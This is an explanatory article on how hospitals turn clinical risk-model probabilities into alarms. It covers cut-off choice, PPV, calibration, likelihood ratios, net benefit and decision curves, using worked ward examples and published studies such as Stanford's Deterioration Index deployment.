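# Clinical risk scores shown as alarms: cut-offs, alert fatigue and clinicians' judgement of risk

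## Risk scores, cut-offs and alarms

A clinical risk score is a number that estimates how likely a patient is to have a particular event within a set period, such as sepsis in the next few hours or transfer to intensive care within a day. Some scores are simple sums. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) assigns points to vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate, and a nurse can add them up on paper. Other scores come from statistical or machine-learning models that run inside the electronic health record and use dozens of measurements. Hospitals usually set a cut-off for a score, and the software raises an alert when a patient's score reaches or exceeds it. Staff may then see the alert but not the score.

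Stanford Hospital in California built a system of this kind around the Deterioration Index, a model from the health-record company Epic Systems. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. Every 15 minutes, the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. When a score crosses the cut-off of 65, a flag appears beside the patient's name in the ward list, a banner appears at the top of the chart, and a message goes to the mobile devices of the nurse and the physician. The banner gives the patient's chance of needing intensive care or a rapid response team (critical care staff who come to the ward) within the next 6 to 18 hours as 1 in 5, and lists what to do next.

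The nurse does not see that the score is 66, that it has risen five points in half an hour, or that the patient in the next bed has a score of 64. The banner shows the same "1 in 5" at 66 as at 90, because that figure is an average for all flagged patients.

The designers chose not to show the risk score, partly because clinicians in design sessions generally preferred an alert for high-risk patients to a prediction for everyone. The team also found that the model ranked patients only moderately well, and feared that staff would take a score of 80 to mean more danger than a score of 70, a finer distinction than the data supported.

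A missing flag on a patient's chart is easier to misread than a flag. The Stanford team tested the model on 6,232 hospital stays, 152 of which included an unplanned transfer to intensive care or a rapid response call. With a cut-off of 65, the model caught a fifth of these events, or about 30. In the other 120 or so, the system would not have flagged the patient in time.

### From the record to the bedside

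Several steps lie between a measurement and a decision, and people make choices at each of them.

A model can use a blood pressure reading only once someone has entered it in the record, which may be well after the nurse took it. For this reason, Yan, Guo and colleagues, who build models at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, train them using entry times rather than measurement times (*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, 2025). A model trained on measurement times would have data in testing that it would not yet have on the ward.

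Next the model turns the record into a score. The Stanford model is a logistic regression (a standard statistical formula for yes-or-no outcomes) with 31 inputs. When a model runs depends on its purpose. One of the Toronto models runs once each morning, before the doctors' rounds.

A score can be read as a probability only if someone has established how often the event occurs at each value. Some models output a probability directly. The Stanford team's "1 in 5" is how often the event occurred in one group, the patients above the cut-off.

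The next step is to choose a cut-off. In Toronto, data scientists give the clinical team a table of what would happen at several possible values. In one hypothetical example covering ten months, raising the cut-off from a probability of 0.19 to 0.59 reduced the number of alerts from 494 to 72, but also the share of events caught from 75% to 19%. Net benefit is a formal method for making this trade-off, which weighs false alerts against true ones by the harm that each error does.

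The message comes next, and then the action. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes an alert at Stanford that told the nurse and physician to hold a short structured meeting and go through a checklist of possible causes. The alert did not require any particular treatment. The score can affect the patient only through the action, which can fail for reasons unrelated to the model. At Duke University, for example, case managers received lists of patients at high risk of readmission but could arrange help for only about a quarter of the flagged discharges.

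### Forms of delivery

The Duke case comes from *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026), a review of prediction models in routine use that sorts the ways of delivering a prediction into five types.

The most common alert is the pop-up, a window that clinicians must answer before continuing other work. This makes it hard to miss, but also makes it the form most closely tied to alert fatigue, in which people respond less because they get too many alerts. A passive display shows the score on a chart or dashboard, where clinicians can look at it when they choose and may never do so.

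A ranked worklist gathers the high-risk patients in one place. Hospital pharmacists use one called PARADE, which orders patients by their risk of a harmful drug reaction so that pharmacists can start with those at highest risk. Unlike the other forms, a ranked worklist can show the order of the scores even when it hides their values.

An order-set link connects the prediction to a preset group of tests and treatments. In one sepsis alert, the clinician ticks a box to open the sepsis orders. The system can also message a team. One hospital's sepsis alert let the nurse page the resident doctor, the pharmacist and the charge nurse to meet at the bedside.

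Hospitals mix these forms. Stanford, for example, uses a passive flag and a mobile message that interrupts. Published studies often leave out details such as the cut-off, so it is hard to tell whether a disappointing result is due to the model or to the way it was delivered. A review of sepsis models, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, suggests that the main obstacle may have shifted from building accurate models to fitting them into ward work.

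### A ward of 1,000 patients

To see how a score's accuracy is measured, suppose 50 of 1,000 ward patients will deteriorate, meaning that they will die on the ward or need intensive care. The base rate, the share of scored patients who deteriorate, is 5%. A model gives each patient a probability of deteriorating, and the hospital sets the cut-off at 10%.

| | Deteriorate | Do not deteriorate | Total |
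|---|---|---|---|
| Alert (10% or more) | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert (below 10%) | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients who set off an alert, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of the other patients who do not set one off, here 855 of 950, or 90%. The nurse who receives an alert needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts followed by deterioration. Despite the high sensitivity and specificity, the PPV here is only 40 of 135, or about 30%, and the other 95 alerts are false.

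The gap arises because the patients who stay well outnumber the others by 19 to 1, and a tenth of a large group is more than four-fifths of a small one. In general:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

With the ward's figures this is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.095), or 0.30. If only 10 patients in 1,000 deteriorated, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 8 true alerts and 99 false ones, and the PPV would drop to about 7%. An alert with a PPV of 30% is still quite informative, because patients with an alert have a 30% risk, compared with 5% for all patients on the ward and just over 1% for those without an alert.

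These numbers are close to what a good current model achieves. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared six scores on 362,926 admissions to the Yale New Haven hospitals. Of these admissions, 4.6% ended in death on a ward or a transfer from a ward to intensive care. The best score was eCART, a machine-learning model. At its high-risk cut-off, it would have flagged 46,682 admissions and caught 12,711 of the 16,693 deteriorations, for a sensitivity of 76%, a specificity of 90% and a PPV of 27%.

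Those figures count each admission once, as the ward example does. Researchers can also count every score separately and check whether the patient deteriorated within 24 hours of it. An alert two days before a transfer is a success under the first method but a false alarm under the second. Under the second method, the same model at the same cut-off had a sensitivity of 42.5% and a PPV of 23%. Two published figures for one product may therefore differ only because the researchers counted differently.

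### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

Sensitivity, specificity and PPV describe a score at one cut-off, whereas discrimination is how well the score ranks patients across its whole range. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who will deteriorate has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who will not. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The ward of 1,000 contains 47,500 such pairs (50 times 950), so a model with an AUROC of 0.90 puts 42,750 of them in the right order. In the Yale comparison, eCART reached 0.895. NEWS, which a nurse can calculate on paper, reached 0.829, higher than Epic's Deterioration Index at 0.808.

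At Stanford, the Epic index had an AUROC of 0.70 for events 6 to 18 hours ahead, and the designers hid the individual scores for this reason. The AUROC does not fully justify that decision, because it summarises how well the index ranks all patients. Only a count of events at each score above 65 could show whether patients who score 80 are at greater risk than those who score 70.

Calibration is a separate property that measures how well predicted probabilities match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk deteriorate. On the example ward, its predictions would average 5% over all 1,000 patients and about 30% over the 135 with alerts. Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that gave every patient on this ward a 5% risk would be perfectly calibrated but could not show which patients were at higher risk.

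The reverse failure, good ranking with wrong probabilities, is harder to spot. If a fault halves every probability on the ward, the order of the patients and the AUROC stay the same, but a patient whose true risk is 16% is given 8% and sets off no alert. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example, using a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. If all the model's probabilities were divided by 100, its AUROC would not change, but even a woman at extremely high risk would fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

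Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a test of two British heart disease models, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, on 2 million patients. The models ranked people almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776 respectively. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk, so at the customary cut-off of a 20% risk over ten years it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while QRISK2 selected 110. Models often overestimate risk in this way when they are used in a hospital or country where the disease is rarer than in their training data.

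This fault is easier to correct in an alarm than in a displayed probability. On the ward with the halved probabilities, the hospital could lower the cut-off from 10% to 5% and get the same 135 alerts. Stanford did something comparable when it chose a cut-off of 65 based on its own patients. But a clinician who reads "8%" on a screen will be misled until someone recalibrates the model.

Scores that run from 0 to 100 can also be mistaken for percentages. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, rescaled their model's probabilities to that range to make them easier to interpret. In live use in one health system, the average score was 53, although fewer than 4% of admissions in the wider study deteriorated. In an earlier set of admissions to the same 21 hospitals, patients with a score of 97 or more deteriorated within 24 hours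 only 14% of the time. This mismatch comes from the rescaling, since the underlying probabilities were fairly well calibrated and, at the top of the range, somewhat too low.

Besides the problem with its scale, Epic's index consistently overestimated risk when Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023) ran it silently in eight hospitals in the American Midwest for *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*. Of scores of 68.3 or more, 10% were followed by deterioration within 12 hours. That is half of Stanford's "1 in 5" at a slightly higher score, though the two teams counted different events over different periods. Some scores are not meant to be probabilities. The model in *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* produces a number without units, which the software turns into an amber or red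 alert.

### Alarm or probability

Clinicians disagree about what a risk score should tell them. In *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, doctors who worked with Q-ADDS, an Australian points score for deterioration, found its values arbitrary and thought the probability of a specific event, such as heart or lung failure, would be more useful. Nurses cared more about being told how to respond to each score, and one senior nurse said that few clinicians, least of all beginners, think in probabilities. This may be because nurses and doctors make different decisions. A nurse who receives an alert has to decide whether to call someone, while the doctor who answers the call has to decide how much to do, which may depend a great deal on whether the risk is 12% or 60%.

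On the example ward, the patients at 12% and 60% set off the same alarm, and a patient at 9% sets off none. Whether this does harm depends on whether staff would have found time to look at the probabilities, read them correctly, and acted differently at 60% than at 12%. It is therefore an empirical question when replacing a probability with an alarm helps clinicians and when it harms their decisions.

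## What is lost when a probability becomes an alarm

Suppose the example ward's model is well calibrated, and that half of the 135 patients with an alarm have a risk of 11% and the other half a risk of 49%. About 33 of the 40 patients who deteriorate after an alarm then come from the higher-risk half and 7 from the lower-risk half. Nurses who see only the alarm cannot tell the two halves apart, so their best estimate for any of these patients is the average, 30%.

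A patient with a 9% risk is only two percentage points below a patient with an 11% risk. But someone who knows only that there was no alarm for the first patient would estimate that patient's risk at just over 1%, the average for patients without an alarm.

The usual measure of how much accuracy this costs is the squared error, which is the square of the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the patient deteriorates, 0 if not). Statisticians call its average over many patients the Brier score. For a patient whose risk is p, a prediction of q has an expected squared error of:

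p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first term comes from chance and remains even when the prediction is perfect. The second is the error added by using q in place of p. On the ward, 30% is wrong by 19 percentage points for every patient with an alarm, so hiding the probabilities adds 0.19², or about 0.036, per alerted patient. The total rises by about a fifth, from 0.174 to 0.210.

The 11% and 49% are invented, but a real alarm can cover differences in risk that are just as large. *Dynamic Prediction of Day Mortality in Patients With Trauma* (Millarch, Kaafarani and colleagues, 2026) tested a model of death within 30 days on 1,829 injured patients in Denmark. At a cut-off of 0.04, the model flagged 184 patients, of whom 56 died (30%, by coincidence the same as on the ward). But 41 of the 184 had scores above 0.50, and 31 of them died (76%). Of the other 143, 25 died (17%). Using 30% for every flagged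 patient, instead of 76% or 17%, would add about 0.06 to the squared error per patient. The model had nearly all of each patient's record in this test, so the differences would probably be smaller early in a hospital stay, when an alarm is most useful.

Statisticians have objected to such splits since at least the 1980s. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, write that splitting a measurement at its median weakens a study as much as discarding a third of its data. In one liver disease model, bilirubin (a blood measurement) explained 31% more of the variation between patients when the researchers kept it continuous than when they split it in two. *Individual participant data meta‐analysis to examine interactions* also reports a loss of about a third from splitting body mass index in pooled trials of exercise during pregnancy. Splitting far from the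 middle loses more information. If a measurement follows a bell curve, separating the top 13.5%, as the ward's alarm does, is equivalent to discarding about 60% of the data.

These objections concern research, where nobody has to decide what to do for an individual patient. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guideline for cancer research, rejects categories for analysis but accepts that decisions require them. A model can also use continuous measurements and divide only the final score into categories.

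### Combining the output with a bedside finding

A clinician who sees a probability can update it after noticing something new at the bedside. Bayes' rule gives the method, which is simplest in odds (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not):

odds after a finding = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a finding is in patients who will deteriorate than in those who will not. For the ward's alarm, it is the sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate, 0.80 ÷ 0.10, or 8. The odds before the alarm are 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 8 gives odds of 0.42, or a probability of 30%. Every patient with an alarm gets the same ratio of 8. With a calibrated probability, the ratio depends on the patient's risk, and is 2.3 for a patient at 11% and 18 for a patient at 49%.

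Now suppose a nurse notices that a patient's skin has become mottled, and suppose mottling is three times as common in patients who will deteriorate as in those who will not.

| What the nurse knows about the patient | Risk before the finding | Risk after the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 49% | 49% | 74% |
| An alarm, but no probability | 30% | 56% |
| Probability of 11% | 11% | 27% |
| Probability of 9% | 9% | 23% |
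| No alarm and no probability | 1% | 3% |

The patient at 9% is worst affected. If the nurse saw that number, she or he would estimate the risk at 23%, more than twice the cut-off. Knowing only that there was no alarm, the nurse would estimate it at 3% and might reasonably do nothing.

*Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, extends the rule to several tests in a row by multiplying their ratios together. This is correct only if the findings are independent among patients with the same outcome. Mottled skin, for example, must be three times as common in patients who will deteriorate as in those who will not, whatever their score. If the model already uses the breathing rate, a nurse who adjusts its probability for fast breathing counts the same evidence twice. Showing the probability does not solve this problem, since staff still need to know what went into it.

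A result's category is most misleading near the cut-off. In *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh (2019) give a made-up example where a fasting blood sugar of 98 mg/dL or more counts as a positive test for diabetes. A positive test has a likelihood ratio of 12 and raises a 10% probability of diabetes to 57%, but a result of exactly 98 has a ratio of only 2.7 and raises it to 23%. Results between 93 and 98 count as negative, which should lower the probability to about 5%, yet they are slightly more common in people with diabetes than in people without it. The ratio for one exact value is hard to estimate without a large database, so laboratories usually work with ranges. *Beyond the cut-off* recommends that they report the ratio for each range of a test for multiple sclerosis alongside the cut-off.

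The Sepsis ImmunoScore, which the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in 2024, applies the same idea to a machine-learning model. A doctor who suspects a serious infection orders the score, which places the patient in one of four risk bands. The doctor then combines the result with the bedside assessment. In *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*, Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues (2024) tested the score on 698 patients from hospitals not involved in its development. The likelihood ratios, from the lowest band to the highest, were 0.1, 0.5, 2.1 and 8.3.

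Based on their patient counts, a yes-or-no alarm with a cut-off between the second and third bands would give every patient above it a ratio of 2.4. That is nearly right for the 276 patients in the third band, 37% of whom had sepsis, but far too low for the 33 in the top band, 70% of whom did. Patients below the cut-off would share an average sepsis rate of 7%, although the rate was 3% in one band and 13% in the other. Watson, Updike and colleagues (2026), in *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores*, found much the same in 6,027 patients, with ratios from 0.15 in the lowest band to 9.76 in the highest. Both teams include employees of Prenosis, the company that makes the score.

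### Reporting only the most likely diagnosis

Many medical AI tools calculate a probability for each possible diagnosis and then report only the most likely one. Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, call this "hardening" and work out what is lost. Their main example is a hypothetical patient who arrives at an emergency department with chest pain.

| Possible cause | Probability | Risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days, given this cause |
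|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux | 52% | 0.1% |
| Muscle or joint pain | 18% | 0.1% |
| Acute coronary syndrome (blocked blood flow to the heart) | 18% | 15% |
| Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) | 8% | 10% |
| Aortic dissection (a tear in the main artery) | 4% | 50% |

Multiplying the probability of each diagnosis by its risk of death or cardiac arrest and adding the results gives 5.6%, which Humpherys and Jones call the propagated risk. If the tool reports only "reflux", the next person to use the report will look up the risk for reflux, which is 0.1%. Of 1,000 patients like this one, about 56 would die or have a cardiac arrest. Twenty of those would have a torn aorta, which the model gave a probability of only 4%.

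Hardening causes two separate errors. It discards information, because two patients can both have reflux as the leading diagnosis at 52% while the other 48% belongs mostly to muscle pain in one and to a torn aorta in the other. It also attaches the wrong risk to the label. The 0.1% is the risk of patients who have reflux, whereas the patients whom the tool labels "reflux" include some with blocked or torn arteries, so more of them die. Humpherys and Jones prove that the extra squared error from using the looked-up risk is the sum of these two errors:

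extra squared error = average variance of patients' risks within each label + average of (actual risk of patients with the label − risk attached to the label)²

An alarm gives the same label to patients with different probabilities, and nobody who sees only the label can recover those differences. Staff may also misjudge how often patients with that label have the event, but this error disappears if someone counts how often it happens and staff use that figure.

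Humpherys and Jones write about diagnoses, but their proof applies to any label that depends only on the model's output, including a yes-or-no alarm. For the ward's alerted patients, the first part of the loss, which comes from hiding the probabilities, is the 0.036 calculated above. The second part depends on what risk staff believe an alarm indicates. If they assume a 50% chance of deterioration, they add (0.50 − 0.30)², or 0.04, which is slightly more than the first part. If they have come to regard alarms as noise and assume a 5% risk, they add about 0.06. Stanford's banner reduces the second part by displaying "1 in 5", but it still hides the probabilities.

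The chest pain case is a weaker argument against alarms. The label fails in this case because the tool reports the most likely diagnosis, however dangerous the others are. An alarm with a 2% cut-off on the propagated risk would go off for this patient.

### When the label and the probability lead to the same decision

A label can lose information and still lead to the right decision. Humpherys and Jones give a condition that guarantees that the label and the propagated risk lead to the same decision. The condition is that the label's risk is further from the threshold for acting than the most that hardening could have changed the risk. That maximum is the total probability of the other diagnoses multiplied by the largest difference between any of their risks and the risk of the leading diagnosis.

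They apply the condition to a hypothetical breast scan. Radiologists grade such scans on the BI-RADS scale, where category 3 ("probably benign") means a cancer risk of no more than about 2%, and category 4A means a risk above 2% and up to 10%. A model gives the scan a 70% probability of category 3, where the cancer risk is 1%, and a 30% probability of category 4A, where it is 6%. The propagated risk, which weights each category's risk by its probability, is 2.5%, above the ceiling for "probably benign". Hardening, which keeps only the more likely category, could change the risk by up to 1.5 percentage points (0.30 × 5). The 1% risk for category 3 is only one point below the ceiling, so the condition fails. If category 3 had a probability of 90%, hardening could change the risk by only half a point, and both methods would put the risk below 2%.

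The equivalent check for an alarm is whether the threshold for an action lies within the range of risks that the alarm covers, which is 11% to 49% in the ward example. If calling a doctor is worthwhile at a risk of 10% or more, it is worthwhile for every patient with an alarm, and knowing a patient's exact risk would not change the decision. But if moving a patient to intensive care is worthwhile only at 40% or more, staff who go by the average risk of 30% would move nobody, although half of the patients with alarms have a risk high enough to justify it.

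The Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the probabilities, cannot show whether a system is useful at a particular threshold, because it does not depend on any threshold. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes two perfectly calibrated systems that look for abnormal blood cells in images and have identical Brier scores. One gives a sixth of the images a probability of 0%, another sixth 100%, and the rest 50%. The other gives half of the images 21% and half 79%. If acting is worthwhile only above 90%, only the first system is useful. A model that gives better probabilities also does not necessarily choose better actions. In *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026), one of five models had the lowest Brier score on two benchmarks but came fourth at choosing the right action on one of them.

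Probabilities can also mislead. The propagated risk is correct if the model's probabilities are right and each diagnosis is equally dangerous for every patient who has it. A clot in the lung is more dangerous than usual when the patient's blood pressure has collapsed, and Humpherys and Jones show that the label's risk can then be closer to the truth than the propagated one. A model's probabilities can be wrong in a new setting. If their breast scan model came from a place where category 3 outnumbered 4A by nine to one, and a clinic with a ratio of six to four began using it, the scan's probabilities should change from 70% for category 3 and 30% for 4A to 28% and 72%, and its cancer risk should be 4.6%.

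They also point out that doctors combine a test result with their own prior estimate, but let a consultant's opinion replace that estimate. An AI output could be treated in either way, and the display rarely makes clear which is right. A nurse who has already estimated a patient's risk from the chart should not multiply that estimate by the likelihood ratio of a model that used the same chart, because this would count the same information twice.

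### When an alarm loses nothing

When staff are deciding whether to take a single action, they need to know only whether the patient's risk is high enough to justify it. An alarm is enough for that, provided that the cut-off suits every patient and staff have no relevant information beyond what the model uses. The patients at 11% and 49% should then get the same response, and showing their probabilities would only give staff more to read.

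The first response to an alarm is often nearly the same for every patient. At Stanford, the nurse and physician were to hold the same short meeting about each flagged patient. Millarch and colleagues would usually show clinicians a probability, but they accept that some uses need a yes-or-no output, such as automated alerts and choosing which cases to review for quality of care. Later decisions vary more. Bhargava and colleagues suggest that a low sepsis score could help a doctor decide to treat a patient outside hospital, while a high one could support giving antibiotics quickly or moving the patient to a higher level of care. A single alarm is also not enough when staff cannot respond to every flagged patient. The Duke case managers, for example, needed to know whom to help first.

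One cut-off seldom suits everyone, because the benefits and harms of acting differ between patients. A hospital that shows only alarms can allow for some of these differences by varying the cut-off. Millarch and colleagues, for example, propose a lower cut-off in the trauma bay than on the ward. It is harder to allow for what staff learn at the bedside, such as a patient's wish to avoid intensive care.

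Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) tested the remaining condition, that clinicians have no information that the model lacks, in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*. They studied 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. Doctors can rate such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine facts about the patient. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the score, then among patients with the same score, their decisions to admit or discharge would have been unrelated to outcomes. But at most scores, including those just above and just below the cut-off, the patients whom doctors admitted were more likely to need urgent treatment, die or return to hospital than those with the same score whom they sent home.

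So the condition failed, but the doctors' extra knowledge improved predictions only a little. Alur and colleagues sorted the patients into seven risk groups using the score and its nine inputs, then checked whether adding the doctor's decision improved the predictions. The squared error fell from 0.144 to 0.136 in 724 test patients, but the difference was not statistically significant. This may understate what the doctors knew, because a decision to admit or discharge reduces a judgement to yes or no. However, admitting everyone with a score of 2 or more would have been right for 60% of patients, compared with 55% for the doctors, and would have missed only slightly more of those who needed care.

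The doctors' judgement was most useful in one of the seven groups. Alur and colleagues describe a rule under which the doctor decides for patients in that group and the decision is automatic for the other 86%. The rule would have admitted 54% of the patients who did not need to be in hospital, while the doctors admitted 77%. Its sensitivity of 97.4% is below the 99% recommended in guidelines, so it is not ready for use. It also needs three outputs (admit, discharge and ask the doctor), and an alarm has only two.

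## How to choose the cut-off

For an alarm to give staff enough information to decide on a single action, its cut-off must be the risk at which that action becomes worthwhile. In 1975, two American doctors, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, published a way to find this risk, which researchers now call the threshold probability.

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. A doctor can treat or not treat, and the patient may or may not have the disease, so there are four possible results. The benefit of acting when needed, B, is how much better off a patient with the disease is with treatment than without it. The harm of acting needlessly, H, is how much worse off a patient without the disease is with treatment than without it. If the probability of disease is p, treatment brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of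 (1 − p) × H. It is worthwhile when the benefit is larger:

p × B > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently p > H ÷ (H + B)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H. It is 50% if they are equal and 10% if B is nine times H. The example ward's cut-off of 10% therefore amounts to a judgement that one response to a patient who will deteriorate is worth nine needless responses.

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, calculate an example threshold for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. They measure harm as the percentage of women who die or become severely ill, and assume 95% for a cancer that doctors miss, 15% for one that they find and treat, and 5% for needless surgery. B is then 95 − 15, or 80, and H is 5, so the threshold is 5 ÷ (5 + 80), or about 6%.

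The cut-off with the fewest errors in their data was 31%. Compared with a cut-off of 6%, it would miss about four more cancers per 100 women and spare about 14 women needless surgery. At the assumed rates, about three more women would die or become severely ill because of the missed cancers, while fewer than one would avoid a serious complication. Counting errors equally gives a bad cut-off here because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary operation.

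The right cut-off depends on the action the alarm is meant to prompt, so one model can need several cut-offs. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that doctors treat suspected malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy. On the example ward, a visit from a nurse has few drawbacks and may be worthwhile at a risk of 5%, far below the 40% assumed earlier for a move to intensive care. An alarm has no correct cut-off until someone has decided what staff should do when it goes off.

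Ward alarms also differ from diagnosis in that the event has not happened yet, and the response may not prevent it. In such cases, Djulbegovic and colleagues set the threshold by dividing the harm of treatment by the share of events it prevents. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give an example that fits this rule. A drug prevents 10% of heart attacks and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of users. The threshold is 1% ÷ 10%, or a 10% risk of a heart attack. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would fall to 5%. A hospital that does not know what share of deteriorations its response prevents cannot do this calculation and has to rely on judgement.

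The usual way to get that judgement is to ask clinicians how many needless interventions they would accept to help one patient who needs one. Their answers vary widely. Van Calster and colleagues report that when researchers asked clinicians in several countries about ADNEX, the thresholds for advanced surgery ranged from 5% to 40%.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Once a hospital has a threshold, it can check whether the model does any good there by calculating its net benefit from the true positives (TP) and false positives (FP):

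net benefit = TP ÷ n − (FP ÷ n) × p ÷ (1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients and p is the threshold probability. At a threshold of 10%, the weight p ÷ (1 − p) is one-ninth, so nine false alerts cancel out one true alert. The ward's 40 true and 95 false alerts per 1,000 patients give 0.040 − 0.095 ÷ 9, or about 0.029. This is as good as an alarm that finds 29 deteriorating patients in every 1,000 and gives no false alerts. Responding to all 1,000 patients gives 0.050 − 0.950 ÷ 9, or about −0.056, which is worse than the zero from responding to nobody.

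*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that the comparison with these two simple policies depends on two event rates. A model is better than treating nobody exactly when its PPV, the share of alerts that are true, is above the threshold. It is better than treating everybody exactly when the event rate among patients without an alert is below the threshold. At a threshold of 10%, the ward's alarm easily meets both conditions, with a PPV of 30% and an event rate of just over 1% among patients without an alert.

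A 10% cut-off suits staff who will accept nine false alerts for each true one, but they should expect to see fewer than nine. The cut-off is the lowest predicted risk that triggers an alert, while the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are true, reflects the average risk of all the patients who trigger one. If only a tenth of the alerts were true, the model would probably be overestimating risk.

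A decision curve repeats the calculation across a range of thresholds. It plots net benefit against the threshold, with one line for the model, one for treating everybody and a flat line at zero for treating nobody. On the example ward, the line for treating everybody would start at a net benefit of 0.05 when the threshold is zero, where false alerts are given no weight, and cross zero at a threshold of 5%, the base rate. The reader picks the range of thresholds that sensible clinicians or patients might hold and looks for the highest line within it.

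Vickers and colleagues illustrate this with an invented study of men whose blood test suggests prostate cancer, 10% of whom have the aggressive kind. The model's line is highest at thresholds from about 2% or 3% up to 20%. The plot ends at 20% because they consider it unreasonable to demand a higher risk before a biopsy. A man whose threshold is below 2% or 3% is worried enough about cancer that he does slightly better to have the biopsy whatever the model's result. At a threshold of 10%, using the model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 biopsies per 100 men without missing any aggressive cancer.

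A hospital cannot use the plot to find the threshold. Net benefit is usually highest at the far left because false positives count for so little there, so a hospital that chose the peak would treat nearly everyone.

A model can look much worse on a decision curve than it does by its AUROC. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) tested a sepsis model on intensive care data. The model's net benefit was modest at low thresholds in an American database and limited in one from Berlin.

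Statisticians disagree about how to treat uncertainty in these plots. Hoessly recommends showing it, because net benefit varies from one sample of patients to the next. Vickers and colleagues reply in effect that someone choosing between two bus routes should take the one with the shorter average time, even if the difference is not statistically significant. That is good advice when the choice can't be delayed, but a hospital that has not yet installed a model can wait and collect more data. Vickers and colleagues accept that confidence intervals help in deciding whether to wait.

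### Letting a formula choose

Many studies choose the cut-off that maximises a statistical index, without considering harms. A common one is Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It gives the two measures equal weight, which makes the trade-off between missed patients and false alarms depend on the base rate, although the weighting looks neutral. On the example ward, catching one more of the 50 deteriorating patients raises sensitivity by 2 percentage points, while one more false alarm among the other 950 lowers specificity by only about 0.1 points. Maximising the index therefore allows up to 19 false alarms for each extra patient caught. At a base rate of 20%, it would allow only four.

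Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, proves that the relative weight Youden's J gives to missed cases and false positives depends entirely on how common the disease is. For a calibrated model, the best cut-off by this index is therefore the base rate. Smits finds it hard to imagine that a cancer doctor would value a missed lung cancer differently in men and women because the disease is more common in men. Smits objects to using the index by default, but it can suit some uses, such as screening for a rare disease, where many false positives may be acceptable because a positive result only sends someone to a doctor.

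Another common choice is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the PPV and sensitivity. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that if a model's probabilities are well calibrated, the cut-off that maximises F1 is half the highest F1 the model can reach. A more accurate model therefore gets a higher cut-off, even though the harms and benefits for patients are the same. If the model has no useful information, the rule flags everyone. Of the 32 performance measures that Van Calster and colleagues assessed, only F1 failed both of their requirements, which were that correct probabilities should get the best score and that a measure should either weigh errors by their harm or be purely statistical.

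The two indices can lead to very different alarms from the same model. In *An interpretable machine learning algorithm enables dynamic 48-hour mortality prediction*, Britsch, Britsch and colleagues (2025) built a model for a German university hospital. Once a day, it estimates each intensive care patient's risk of dying there within 48 hours. Death within 48 hours followed 4.5% of patient days. They tested both cut-offs on 30,171 patient days.

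| | Highest Youden's index | Highest F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 2.1% | 20.0% |
| Patient days with an alarm | 29.0% | 4.5% |
| Alarms per day in a ten-bed unit | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Sensitivity | 85.7% | 43.7% |
| PPV | 13.7% | 45.2% |

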